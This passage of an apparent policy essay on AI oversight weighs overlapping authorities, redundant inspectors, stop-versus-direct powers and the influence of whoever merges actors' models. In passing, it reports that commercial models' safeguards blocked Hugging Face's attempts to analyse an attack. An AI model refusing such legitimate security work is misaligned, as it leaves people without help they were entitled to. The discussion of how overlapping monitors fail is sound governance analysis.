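Step five treats each overlap as something to manage. Theorists of polycentric governance, including Elinor Ostrom, see more value in overlap, because a second body can act when the first fails. If the Commission turned out to have no power over pre-release tests, for example, California could still take OpenAI to court.

As evidence of the danger, Leveson cites a study of the steel industry, which found that 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where different groups were working together, although these were a small share of all work areas. This doesn't prove that sharing the work caused the incidents, because jobs that need two crews may be more dangerous to begin with.

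A backup inspector helps only if having one doesn't make both inspectors much less careful. Suppose one inspector misses a dangerous test 10% of the time. Two equally careful inspectors will both miss it only 1% of the time. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and misses the test 40% of the time, both will miss it 16% of the time, which is worse than having one careful inspector. Two inspectors do better than one only if each misses less than about 32%, the square root of 10%. These figures assume that the inspectors' mistakes are independent, but if the Commission and an outside evaluator both rely on the same documents from a laboratory, they will tend to miss the same things.

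The shootdown shows the risk of relying on backups that depend on each other. The fighters had electronic identification, a visual check, the radar plane's controllers and a senior officer aboard that plane, but none of these stopped them from firing. The senior officer heard the fighters' radio calls but expected the pilots to ask for guidance before they fired.

The same fighters also had a well-designed overlap. The lead pilot's radar covered everything up to 25,000 feet, and the second pilot's covered everything above 20,000 feet. Both searched the shared 5,000 feet, and the lead pilot had final responsibility for it. This arrangement keeps the backup and makes clear who is in charge, so the two views of overlap are easier to reconcile than they first appear.

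Overlapping powers to stop a test are usually safer than overlapping powers to direct it. When two bodies can each give directions, they may contradict each other, as happened over Überlingen. Bodies that can each stop a test rarely interfere with each other, because a second order to stop changes nothing.

But stopping isn't always safe. Leveson contrasts a missile, which harms nobody if it stays on the ground, with a medicine, which a patient may die without. Most AI tests are more like the missile, but people may need a released model, as Hugging Face did when commercial models' safeguards blocked its attempts to analyse the attack. A rule that lets any of several bodies order a stop therefore makes more sense for tests than for models that people already depend on.

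### The power of whoever joins the models

Someone has to run the procedure, and that person or organisation takes over part of the designer's role. It may have no power over any laboratory, but it decides how the combined model looks. The threshold alone can change the result completely:

| Threshold | Overlaps | Conditions with one owner | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 3, direct control only | 1 | 5 | 2 |
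| *t* = 2, help or delay allowed | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| *t* = 1, persuasion allowed | 8 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows use the same scores for the same four actors. An organiser who didn't want to embarrass anyone could choose *t* = 1 and truthfully report that there were no gaps to publish.

The organiser also decides whose answers count. In the Dutch welfare study, the researchers merged the participants' maps and did the rest of the analysis themselves. In Iceland, Björnsdóttir and colleagues asked whether the model should include the government agency for occupational safety, which investigates accidents at work. The recorded answer, from the head of an engineering company and a professor, was no, on the grounds that the agency was no more a direct participant in the project than the police were. That reason is defensible, but the agency might have answered differently.

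No obvious candidate for the job in AI oversight is neutral. A laboratory knows the most about its own tests but also stands to gain the most from a flattering model. The Commission would be describing its own powers while they were still in dispute. An outside evaluator has less at stake but depends on laboratories for access.

A few restrictions would keep the organiser mostly recording the models rather than shaping them. It should publish every original model beside the combined one and show the results at all three thresholds. Only the actor a row belongs to should be able to change it, though others could attach objections. The organiser should not be able to assign a gap to anyone.

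The organiser's choice of whom to invite is harder to restrict. The attacked platform's security, for example, was a gap at *t* = 2 until Hugging Face joined the analysis. An open invitation would let companies like Hugging Face add themselves before an attack, but it would also bring in more rows than anyone could check, so the organiser would have to decide which to check first.
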